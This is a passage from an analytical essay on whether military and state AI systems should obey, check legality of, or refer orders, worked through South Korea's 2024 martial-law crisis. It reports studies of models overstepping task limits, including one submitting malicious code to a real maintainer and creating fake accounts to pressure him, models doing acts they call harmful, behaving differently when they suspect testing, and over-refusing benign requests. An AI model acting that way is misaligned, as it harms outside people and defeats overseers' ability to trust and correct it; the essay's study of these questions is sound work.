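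Part of their reasoning comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this law assumes human agents must obey the law themselves and remain accountable if they break it. This makes it harder for an employer to profit from a crime by having someone else commit it. An employer who can give the job to a machine with no such duty no longer needs a willing accomplice. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should therefore verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power.

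A referring system stops and asks a designated human or institution when an order's legality or authority is disputed. The closest proposal is the rule that several officials must approve an order and a judge may veto it, although that rule would also cover undisputed orders. South Korea's defence ministry has considered a similar procedure for human soldiers, who would object to an order and then wait for someone to assess it. With referral, the machine does not have to make the hardest legal judgements, but it still has to recognise that there is a dispute, and its designers have to choose whom it asks and what it does while it waits.

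AI companies have published rules for their own models that do not fully match any one of these designs. Anthropic trains its Claude models using Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes this passage. The passage also compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, treating it as one of the many participants whose cooperation a power grab needs.

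This approach resembles a law-checking system, except that Claude has to judge legitimacy as well as legality. The broader test could identify a president who dismantles a democracy using only lawful acts. But it is also vaguer, and in a constitutional crisis both sides usually claim to be legitimate.

OpenAI relies more on ranking instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" that determines which instructions take priority when they conflict, along with red-line principles on human safety and human rights. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging morality for a great many people.

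The robots in the military scenario lacked a ranking like this. But OpenAI ranks itself, the businesses that build products on its models, and their users. An army would need to rank presidents, parliaments and courts, and that ranking is much harder to write because they can disagree about which has the final say.

### Who decides what the law is

The most obvious objection to a law-checking system is that the law may be unclear when the order arrives. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves ask what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list choices that somebody would have to make in advance, including which country's laws and which areas of law apply, whether to interpret them by their wording or their purpose, and how certain it must be that the system will comply. Two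 systems that interpret the same emergency power differently could give opposite answers to the same order.

Kolt and colleagues describe obeying the law as a "lower bound", to which developers can add other rules. A less demanding rule could require AI systems to refuse only plainly illegal orders, the same threshold that applies to human soldiers, or only acts on a short list, such as stopping a parliament from voting. The systems could then refuse the worst orders without deciding whether there was a real emergency, but they would still carry out many earlier orders that looked innocent, such as moving troops to the capital.

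Leaders could also change the rules. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look up the law in regularly updated databases, which would give whoever updates them some control over what the systems refuse. Military leaders could also use AI to write legal justifications good enough to persuade their own systems. In another scenario in Forethought's paper, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let him continue.

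Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that some safeguards are difficult for one person to remove. A government cannot change its contract with an AI supplier on its own, and officials who share control of a system would resist losing it. They also expect that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Even safeguards that a determined leader could remove might therefore prevent many attempts. This is less reassuring if prosecutors are right that Yoon had been planning for more than a year.

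An AI system that obeys the law can even help someone who has already seized power. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) points out that language models with safety training routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even though some rules come from an illegitimate authority. Such a system might refuse a president's order to close parliament, then refuse to help legislators evade his decree closing it.

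### False facts and real attacks

A system that knows the law perfectly can still apply it to false facts. Suppose a president orders the system to clear the parliament, claiming that armed infiltrators have taken it over. If that were true, the order could well be lawful. Designers could require the system to confirm such claims with sources the president does not control, or to refer the order to someone who can check. They could also let it reconsider if its cameras show politicians and their staff when it arrives. Each check is something else the president could tamper with, but he would have to deceive several sources at once, and keep doing so until the operation was over.

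The opposite danger is that the system refuses to act against real infiltrators. An enemy who knew its rules might stage a legal dispute to paralyse it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that overly cautious rules can have serious drawbacks, and warn that these drawbacks make the rules easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

Designers could reduce this risk by allowing refusals only when an order is aimed at the country's own institutions or citizens, so that air defences, for example, would always respond. This would not help much during an attack inside the capital. In that case, a system that refers orders to a judge or another designated official might do better than one that refuses outright, provided that someone was always available to answer quickly.

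Designers would still have to decide what the system does if nobody answers. If it goes ahead, a president planning a coup can get his way by cutting off the judge's phone. If it waits, a foreign attacker can cut off the phone to block a defensive order. Neither setting is safe against both threats, so the choice would have to depend on the kind of order. Waiting is probably better for an order to enter a parliament and worse for an order to shoot down a missile.

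### The manufacturer's veto

A company that trains a military AI system to refuse certain orders gains some power over the army that uses the system. This became a public dispute in 2026, after Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (quoted in Hall, *The Dictatorship Eval*).

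On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a similar designation made under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

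The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so the ruling does not settle whether an AI system should refuse an unlawful order. The majority's concern also applies to systems that obey every order, because a company that can change its model after selling it could interfere with those too. An army worried about this could control updates itself and buy from several companies, whichever design it chose.

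Supporters of law-following AI propose taking the rules from legislatures and courts instead. Kolt and colleagues argue that democratic law has a public legitimacy that company policies lack. An essay in Lawfare similarly questions where the authority behind Anthropic's constitution comes from. Using public law would help, but a company would still have to train its AI to follow that law, and it could make mistakes or be pressed to favour the government.

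Research on Chinese models shows that refusals can be political. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with requests that were identical except for where the political activity took place. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often when a request involved organising people, even peacefully and in support of the government. China requires AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, but the experiments could not separate the effects of regulation, training data and the developers' own choices.

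Hall also gives the argument for leaving these decisions to elected governments. An official might ask an AI system to "optimize citizen engagement scoring", and the model might not be able to tell whether this was ordinary administration or repression. If it refuses every request that could be misused, it will be useless for much legitimate government work, and private companies will be overruling elected officials. Hall thinks this argument is partly right. He thinks models should be better at recognising what they are helping to build, while democratic institutions, regulation and contracts should determine what they do about it.

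### Do models refuse to help with power grabs?

In March 2026, Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. He counted a model as resisting if it refused or meaningfully pushed back. When he asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%.

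The differences between the models almost disappeared when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code made its authoritarian purpose clear, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose. Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings, but small scoring errors could not explain such a large gap between direct requests and coding tasks. The gap matters for military systems because a president planning a coup would be more likely to send them routine-looking tasks than to announce his purpose.

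*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests involving power. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from someone else. The refusal rate for this last group, which the paper calls power grabbing, rose from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

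These rates are hard to judge because many of the requests did not resemble a coup. They involved workplaces, markets and universities as well as governments, and none specified an illegal method, so helping was not necessarily wrong. The models also refused 20.3% of sensitive requests unrelated to power, so some of the refusals probably reflect general caution. Still, they were clearly more likely to refuse when a whole society would lose power. The odds of refusing a power grab also roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which could matter if one military AI system passed orders to another.

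### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

The two designs other than the obedient one assume that a system which can recognise a forbidden act will stop before carrying it out. An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

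In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure him into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before the attack, indicating that the software's maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

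After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

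Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. A military system with the same flaw might conclude that an unlawful operation was a drill.

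In a larger test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer, and Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never did. Later Anthropic models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested on whether they act as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

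These models exceeded their limits to finish a task, and nobody ordered them to attack the maintainer, so the experiments do not show how a model would respond to a commander's unlawful order. They do suggest that asking a system whether an act is allowed is a poor way to predict whether it will do it. To find out whether its systems would obey the law, an army would have to watch them during long, difficult missions that they did not recognise as tests.

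### When no one agent is responsible

AI systems that behave well alone may not behave well in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the models had to choose between safety and cost. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

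Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of only 3 points, the smallest of the five models.

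The researchers attributed much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing sick patients and try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried a rule that resembles a referring system, in which any coder with a safety concern had to take it to the manager. It did not close the gap on the sepsis task. An agent working on one part of the software may never see how the whole program affects patients, and then it has no concern to report. AI systems that each handled one part of a military operation could have the same problem, because clearing a flight or unlocking a gate can look harmless to a system that has no information about the soldiers'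 plans.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole team and made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished product, with the power to change any part of it. The study covered only Claude models, and none of its tasks tested how agents respond to military orders, though some of the other tasks, on writing consulting proposals, included requests for help with evading sanctions or manipulating election sentiment. If an army copied the arrangement, one system would need to see the whole operation and be able to stop it, and a president planning a coup would try to control that system first.

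## What would automated systems have done at each decision point?

People made every important decision on 3 December 2024 and in the weeks that followed. South Korea's armed forces have since begun to replace some people with machines, mostly in jobs such as monitoring fences.

### What South Korea is automating

About 22,000 soldiers guard the front line facing North Korea. In April 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said that AI surveillance would let the ministry cut that number to about 6,000. The target date is 2040, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The main reason for the cut is a shortage of young men. The active-duty force shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, and the number of eligible male conscripts could fall to 100,000 a year by 2045.

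The ministry does not yet have the computers for this. It estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, but it has around 500, according to Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. It has little secure space for more, and the intelligence service's rules forbid it from using private cloud companies.

The army is also testing robots alongside soldiers. In a minefield drill early in 2026, four-legged robots and drones went ahead of the armoured vehicles, according to Dawn's *South Korea plans to deploy AI, drones to breach enemy minefields* (2026). Hwang's *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* (2026) reports that the army wants similar machines in its maintenance, supply and medical units. In July the army began trials in Gangwon Province of squads that combine soldiers with drones, legged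 robots and autonomous vehicles, according to an AI-generated summary, OECD's *South Korean Army Tests AI-Enabled Manned-Unmanned Combat Squads*. None of these accounts describes a machine that can accept or refuse an order.

In July 2022, the chief of the Presidential Security Service (PSS) signed an agreement with the science ministry to develop AI for X-ray screening and to plan a guard system combining people and robots, according to Kim Bong-su's *Presidential Office Security to Be Managed by Artificial Intelligence*. The chief, Kim Yong-hyun, passed on Yoon's martial law orders as defence minister two years later. The X-ray project has made the most visible progress. Its software, trained on data covering more than 600,000 types of hazardous material, alerts the scanner's operator, and the PSS plans to use it fully from 2027, according to Asia Economy's *Presidential Security Service's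 "AI X-ray" Technology Registered with U.S. Patent* (2026).

Prosecutors alleged that Lee Kwang-woo, the head of Yoon's bodyguards, asked ChatGPT about martial law and "dissolution of the National Assembly" at 20:30, two hours before the declaration. His lawyer did not deny the questions but said that investigators had the time wrong and that Lee asked them after Yoon's broadcast, according to Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President's Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About 'Martial Law'* (2025). If the prosecutors are right, Lee probably knew about the declaration in advance. In both versions he was looking something up, and no order passed through the chatbot. A correct answer would have been that the constitution gives the president no power to dissolve the Assembly.

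South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It does not cover AI used solely for national defence and security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The Assembly's judiciary committee discussed this exemption two weeks after martial law. Democratic Party member Kim Yong-min objected that the bill left the definition of defence AI to a presidential decree, which could exempt almost anything. He pointed out that someone had just tracked lawmakers' locations and asked whether AI could be used in the same way. The science minister replied that defence needed its own legislation, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

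Removing the exemption would not have changed much. The Act mostly requires businesses to assess, document and label their AI systems. Its largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). An older law, the General Act on Public Administration, is more relevant. Article 20 lets authorities use fully automated systems, including AI, to issue administrative decisions, except where the authority has discretion, according to Chambers' *A blueprint for AI governance*. That exception already keeps a human in charge of many civilian decisions, but it probably does not cover a general's order to his troops.

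### The helicopters

What follows is reasoning from the record, not a finding about any real system. It replaces one person at a time with an obedient, law-checking or referring system and assumes that everyone else acts as they did. Yoon and his defence minister would have known which kind of system they had and could have worded their orders to suit it, so the comparison probably overstates how well the law-checking and referring systems would have worked.

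At 22:48 the special forces asked to fly into Seoul's restricted airspace. A system in Colonel Kim Moon-sang's place would have had a request from a genuine army unit and Yoon's broadcast declaring martial law, but no clear reason for the flight. The proclamation banning the Assembly's activities did not exist yet. The ordinary rule against unexplained aircraft in that airspace still applied.

An obedient system would have cleared the flight at once, avoiding the 43-minute delay caused by the colonel's refusals. The first helicopters landed about 19 minutes after clearance, so without the delay they would have landed at about 23:07.

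| Event | Actual time | With immediate clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 23:31 | 22:48 |
| First landings | About 23:50 | About 23:07 |
| Soldiers break into the main building | 00:36 | 23:53 |
| Last of the 24 flights | 01:18 | 00:35 |

There is no reliable count of how many members were inside at any of these times. If the 190 who voted arrived at a steady rate between the declaration at 22:27 and the vote at 01:02, about 1.2 arrived each minute, which would put 49 inside at 23:07, 105 at 23:53 and 152 at 00:31. By Kwak's account, Yoon was complaining at 00:31 that there were too few members for a vote, so the estimate may be slightly high, but it is not unreasonable.

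With 105 members inside at 23:53, the Assembly would have needed 46 more for a majority. The soldiers could have prevented a majority without removing anyone, by keeping out 40 of the 85 members still on their way. That suited their mission to "blockade and secure" the building much better than dragging 40 politicians out of a hall on live television. All 240 soldiers who came by air would also have arrived 13 minutes before the session opened.

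This calculation assumes that the soldiers were ready to leave at 22:48, that they needed the same 46 minutes to get from the landing site into the building, and that the members did not hurry when they saw the helicopters. It also assumes that the soldiers would have used the extra time. Their commander says he never intended to enter the plenary hall, and if he had waited inside for clearer orders, they would have lost much of that time. Still, immediate clearance could well have stopped the vote.

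A law-checking system would have refused the flight, as the colonel did, until someone stated its purpose. But someone could have entered "counter-terrorism" on the request, and the system would have needed other information to detect that this was false. Even an honest entry, such as "secure the National Assembly", would not obviously have broken a rule, because soldiers can lawfully guard a parliament. The crews later mentioned their destination. *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a transcript in which one of them spoke of going to the Assembly "one more time". A system monitoring that conversation would have detected the destination after the first trip.

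A system that referred the decision to a human might have done worse than the colonel. If its designers had told it to consult his superior, the question would have gone to Lee Jin-woo, who was sending his own troops to the Assembly. If Lee had approved the flight within five minutes, the helicopters would have landed at about 23:12, 38 minutes earlier than they did.

### Tracking the politicians' phones

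When the counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, asked the police to help find the people on his arrest list, a police system for locating phones would have had Yeo's identity and a list of names, but no warrant. It could have instantly compared the names with the public list of Assembly members.

An obedient system might have rejected Yeo's request because he was not in the police chain of command. But Yoon could have supplied the necessary authority in one of his calls to the police chief, Cho Ji-ho. The system would then have located every target whose phone was on. Lee Jae-myung would have been easy to find because he was livestreaming his journey.

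A law-checking system handles orders like this one best. Police ordinarily need a judge's permission to obtain phone location records, and a machine can easily check whether the document granting it is missing, without having to work out what Yeo was planning or whether there was an emergency.

The check became harder at 23:25, when the martial law commander issued his proclamation. Emergency martial law allows special measures on warrants, so Yeo could have argued from then on that he did not need one. The Assembly members would still have had immunity from arrest, but the former judges on the list had none. A law-checking system that treated the declaration as valid might have blocked a request to locate the Speaker but allowed one to locate a retired chief justice.

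A referring system could have sent the request to a judge, roughly as ordinary procedure requires. If no judge replied, the system could wait, which would protect everyone on the list.

The AI Basic Act would not clearly cover such a system today. It classes some uses of AI as "high-impact", including analyzing faces and fingerprints for criminal investigations or arrests. The definitions translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) do not list phone location. The government could add it by presidential decree, or argue that the tracking was a matter of national security.

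### Removing the members

The order to bring out the members reached a battalion commander only minutes before the vote. Obedient machines would have passed it down the chain of command in seconds, leaving half an hour to act. The furniture barricades could still have blocked them, but machines would not have stalled, asked the same question twice or decided that the order looked political.

Automated systems would also have obeyed the orders that limited force. According to defence ministry data in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* (2024), the troops deployed that night had more than 10,000 live rounds with them but had not issued them to individual soldiers. An obedient system would have followed Yoon's instruction not to carry live ammunition as exactly as the order to clear the hall, and would have stopped following it if he had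 withdrawn it.

The law is clearest here because emergency martial law does not extend to the Assembly. A law-checking system that ranked the constitution above other rules should have refused, without having to determine whether North Korea was about to attack.

The ranking is essential because the proclamation was also a written rule. The first article of Park's proclamation banned the National Assembly's activities, and the constitution does not protect members from arrest if they are caught committing a crime. A system that treated the proclamation as valid law could have concluded that every member in the hall was committing a crime and so could be arrested. Yoon seems to have reasoned similarly when, according to Cho's lawyer, he told the police chief to arrest members for violating martial law.

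A less direct order could also have got around the check. Cutting power to part of a building is routine, and a system that controlled only the switchboard might have had no information about the electronic vote upstairs. It could have cut the power before the vote, as soon as someone sent the command, although the members might then have voted by hand.

A system that referred orders to a person would have done well here if its designers had chosen the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, as that person. He was in the building and could have said no immediately. If they had chosen the next officer up, the system would have asked Kwak about his own order, the same mistake Lee Sang-hyun made.

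Any of the three systems could also have logged the order, and a log that nobody could delete would have settled whether the defence minister meant troops or Assembly members. Leaders who knew about the log might have been afraid to give the order, or might have chosen vaguer words.

### Between the vote and the lifting of martial law

After 01:02, a system with a news feed would have received reports that 190 members had voted to end martial law. To prevent a dispute about the number, the Assembly's voting computer could have sent the result directly to the army's systems, with a digital signature to show where it came from, but soldiers could have cut that connection.

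An obedient system would have kept following orders from Yoon and his commanders until 04:30. If Yoon had ordered a second attempt to clear the hall, it would have made one.

A law-checking system would have had trouble determining whether martial law was still in force, which the Speaker and the defence ministry disputed. No court was going to rule on that during the night, so a system that had to settle it before doing anything could have been unable to act for three and a half hours.

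An automated system could avoid deciding whether martial law had formally ended if its rules dealt with particular acts. Obstructing the National Assembly was unlawful and withdrawing soldiers was lawful in either case. The system could have refused orders to obstruct the Assembly and carried out orders to withdraw while politicians argued about the status of the declaration.

A system that referred the decision to the authorities would have received a yes from the president and a no from the Speaker. Its designers would probably want it to stop at that point, but a row of robots stopped in front of the plenary hall would still block the door. To prevent this, someone would have had to instruct the robots before the operation to leave the grounds whenever the authorities disagreed.

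### Power and water for the media

An obedient system controlling electricity and water could have done little with the interior minister's vague request to the fire service. To cut off a newspaper, it would have needed an address, a time and a command to close a valve, so the minister, or someone below him, would have had to state the order plainly.

That would have removed some of his deniability, but also the chance for officials to soften the order, as the head of the fire service and his deputy did when they passed it on. Software that received "cut supply at midnight" would have passed on exactly that. If the valves were automatic, it would not have mattered that the local fire stations were unprepared.

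A law-checking system could not have relied on press freedom alone, because emergency martial law allows special measures affecting the press. It would have done better to check the fire service's own powers. Firefighters may need to cut the electricity to a burning building, so the system could have required a report of a fire or similar danger, which the order lacked. Here too, an ordinary rule about the agency's job would have been easier to apply than a constitutional principle, though a false report of a fire could have satisfied it.

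Deciding to silence a newspaper in an emergency by cutting its power and water surely involves discretion, so the law on automated administrative decisions would point towards referring the order to a human. But the interior minister had authority over the fire service, and he would only have confirmed the order. A judge would have been a better choice, and the newspapers would have kept their power and water while the system waited for an answer.

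The AI Basic Act lists energy supply and drinking water production as high-impact areas. Because the Act exempts AI used solely for defence and security, it would probably still cover a utility's AI system that soldiers wanted to use. The utility might then have to publish a risk management plan, but nothing in the Act's definitions would require its system to refuse a minister.

### The warrant on 3 January

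An automated gate at Yoon's residence would have had more information than most of the officers had on 3 December. The court had issued the warrant three days before the investigators arrived, leaving time to verify it. The gate would also have had Park Chong-jun's refusal to let the investigators in, but no instruction from the acting president, Choi Sang-mok.

An obedient system would have kept the gate shut, because Park's order was the highest one in force. It would also have kept the gate shut on 15 January. The guards who stayed indoors that day probably feared prosecution, but the threat of prosecution or a lost pension would not have deterred an automated system.

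Arming the system would have made the standoff much more dangerous. Before the second arrest attempt, Lee Kwang-woo allegedly told his team to run out with submachine guns if the police broke through the second gate, Gizmodo reported. The police reached the inner gate, and no guards ran out. Armed robots under an obedient system would have gone out if Lee had given them the same order.

The actions of a law-checking system would have depended on how much law its designers required it to check. Confirming that a warrant existed was easy, but it was harder to establish whether the Corruption Investigation Office could investigate insurrection, which the Supreme Court did not finally decide for 18 months. A system that had to resolve every objection first would have kept the investigators waiting in the road.

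Its designers could have given it the simpler rule of honouring a court's warrant until a court suspends it. The gate would then have opened on 3 January, and Yoon could have raised his objections with a judge while in custody, as he later did. The rule leaves the legal dispute to the courts, as a security agency should want, and would work just as well if the warrant later turned out to be invalid.

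A referring system would most naturally have asked Choi, who had authority over the PSS. But he had not answered the investigators' own request, and he probably would not have answered a machine either. If the system treated his silence as an instruction to keep the gate shut, Park would have won without having to persuade any guards. Choi would have had to speak up to stop the arrest only if the system followed the court by default.

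### Deleting the phone records

An obedient system would have deleted the commanders' phone records within seconds of Yoon's order. This order needed no soldiers and would have been the hardest to reverse of all the orders considered here.

The system would have been able to identify the records' owners, and by 6 December it could also have identified them as likely suspects from the news. The law against destroying evidence applied, as did a more ordinary rule, cited by Kim Dae-kyung of the PSS, against remotely deleting data from a user's phone. A law-checking system could have enforced the second rule without judging whether anyone had committed insurrection.

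Even a law-checking system might have approved the remote log-out on 6 December, because the staff had a security reason for it, a leaked user ID. Two courts later reached opposite verdicts, and the system would have had to predict which court was right. On the technical facts alone, it would probably have gone ahead.

Referring the decision to someone else suits this case well because nothing urgent depends on deleting a call log. The system could have locked the records, copied them to a court's server and waited weeks for an answer. For the log-out, it could have saved the data and then immediately closed the exposed account. It should not have asked the head of the Presidential Security Service (PSS), because he approved the log-out himself.

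| Decision point | Obedient system | Law-checking system | Referring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter clearance | Clears the flight at 22:48 | Refuses until someone gives a plausible purpose | Probably clears it if it asks the army |
| Phone tracking | Tracks everyone once someone in its chain of command orders it | Refuses without a warrant; less certain after 23:25 | Waits for a judge |
| Removing members | Starts at 00:31 | Refuses if it ranks the constitution above the proclamation | Refuses if it asks the Speaker |
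| Vote to lifting | Keeps taking orders from Yoon | Refuses to obstruct the Assembly, but may stall on whether martial law is over | Gets opposite answers from Yoon and the Speaker |
| Media utilities | Cuts them off once the order is specific | Refuses unless someone reports a fire or similar danger | Confirms the order if it asks the minister; waits if it asks a judge |
| Warrant on 3 January | Keeps the gate shut | Opens it if a warrant is enough; stalls if it must settle every objection | Gets no answer from Choi |
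| Phone records | Deletes them | Keeps the call logs, but may approve the log-out | Keeps a copy and waits |

### Who answers the question?

Much of what the referring system does in the table depends on whom its designers would have chosen, years earlier, for it to consult. Yoon could not be the person consulted about his own orders. The Speaker was a good judge of whether soldiers should be in his building, but he was also a party to the dispute and among the first people Yeo's teams meant to arrest. He might also have been hard to reach for part of the evening, when he was climbing a fence. A system that depended on him would have needed a list of deputies, which a plotter could have used to choose whom else to arrest.

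Judges were less involved in the dispute but slower. In January 2025 one court took three days to dismiss Yoon's objection to the warrant, and another took one day to reject his petition for release. Those rulings were quick by legal standards, but the members in the Assembly hall had half an hour. In that time, a judge on night duty could have answered a narrow question, such as whether soldiers may remove members before a vote, but not whether the declaration was valid. Yoon might also have claimed that martial law let him override the judge, since it allows special measures on the powers of the courts.

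One way to handle disagreement would be to assign each kind of decision to a particular official in advance. The Speaker could decide on the use of force inside the Assembly's grounds, a judge on arrests, searches and evidence, and the president or acting president on the response to foreign attacks. On 3 December, this would have let Speaker Woo veto the removal of Assembly members and left Yoon in command of border defence.

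Yoon had just called his opponents "anti-state forces", so he would have replied that the operation at the Assembly was part of the defence against North Korea. The system should therefore assign the question by where the force will be used, not by what the president says it is for, because a machine can check whether coordinates are inside the Assembly's fence but has no comparable way to check whether the opposition is colluding with North Korea.

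An automated system also needs a rule for when it gets no answer, and waiting is not always the right one. Waiting would have protected phone records and politicians' locations, but at the gate on 3 January it would have shielded Yoon from a court's arrest warrant. The system should probably take whichever course a court could more easily reverse, which means withholding the records and letting the investigators in. This rule does not settle the helicopter request, because the harm from an hour's delay could be irreversible if the emergency were real.

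### A real attack or a forged order

If the special forces had sent the same request at 22:48 because North Korean commandos had seized the Assembly, an obedient system would have got the first soldiers there by 23:07. The colonel's delay would have given the commandos another 43 minutes.

But a unit responding to a real attack could have answered the colonel's question. It could have said within seconds that armed infiltrators were in the parliament, and the police at the gates could have confirmed or denied it. The delay on 3 December lasted so long partly because the special forces could not give a clear reason. A rule that requires a stated purpose would therefore cause less delay in a real attack than it did that night, as long as the system could check the answer quickly and the attackers had not cut off the people who could confirm it.

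The order to remove the members is a harder test. In a hostage rescue, soldiers would break into the hall and carry politicians out, which is physically similar to what Yoon is said to have ordered. A law-checking system with a flat ban on removing members would leave the hostages with the commandos. The rule could make an exception for members who want to leave, but frightened people do not always cooperate with armed rescuers. Referral to the Speaker would fail if he were also being held at gunpoint. The designers would have to require outside evidence of an attack before the exception applied, and a president would have a reason to fake that evidence.

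Using AI to supply that evidence brings its own risk. Suon Choi, in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, warns that imperfect systems may misread an adversary's behaviour, and that faster decisions could leave less time to communicate and calm a crisis. If sensors wrongly reported an emergency, a president could claim in good faith that one existed.

A president might also provoke a real armed conflict to justify martial law. Yoon has been convicted over drone flights into North Korea that were meant to create such a pretext. If Pyongyang had retaliated, a system checking whether the declaration was lawful would have found an armed conflict and might have accepted the declaration. It could still have refused to help stop the Assembly's vote, because stopping the vote is unlawful even during a real war.

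If an automated security system opened the gate to anyone with a warrant, an assassin could try to get in with a forged one. By 3 January the PSS had had three days to contact the court, and the investigators showed the original document, so a careful system could have verified the warrant through a separate channel. It could also have admitted a few investigators at a time while bodyguards stayed with Yoon. Someone who had stolen the court's digital keys might still have got a forged warrant accepted.

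A forged ruling suspending the warrant could also have kept the gate closed, which would have helped Yoon's side as much as a forged warrant would help an assassin. The system would need to check both documents in the same way.

Obedient systems are no safer from forgery. They check only who sent an order, so an intruder with Park's credentials could have opened the gate, locked it or wiped the phone server. The same intruder would have had less control over a law-checking system, which would still have required the warrant.
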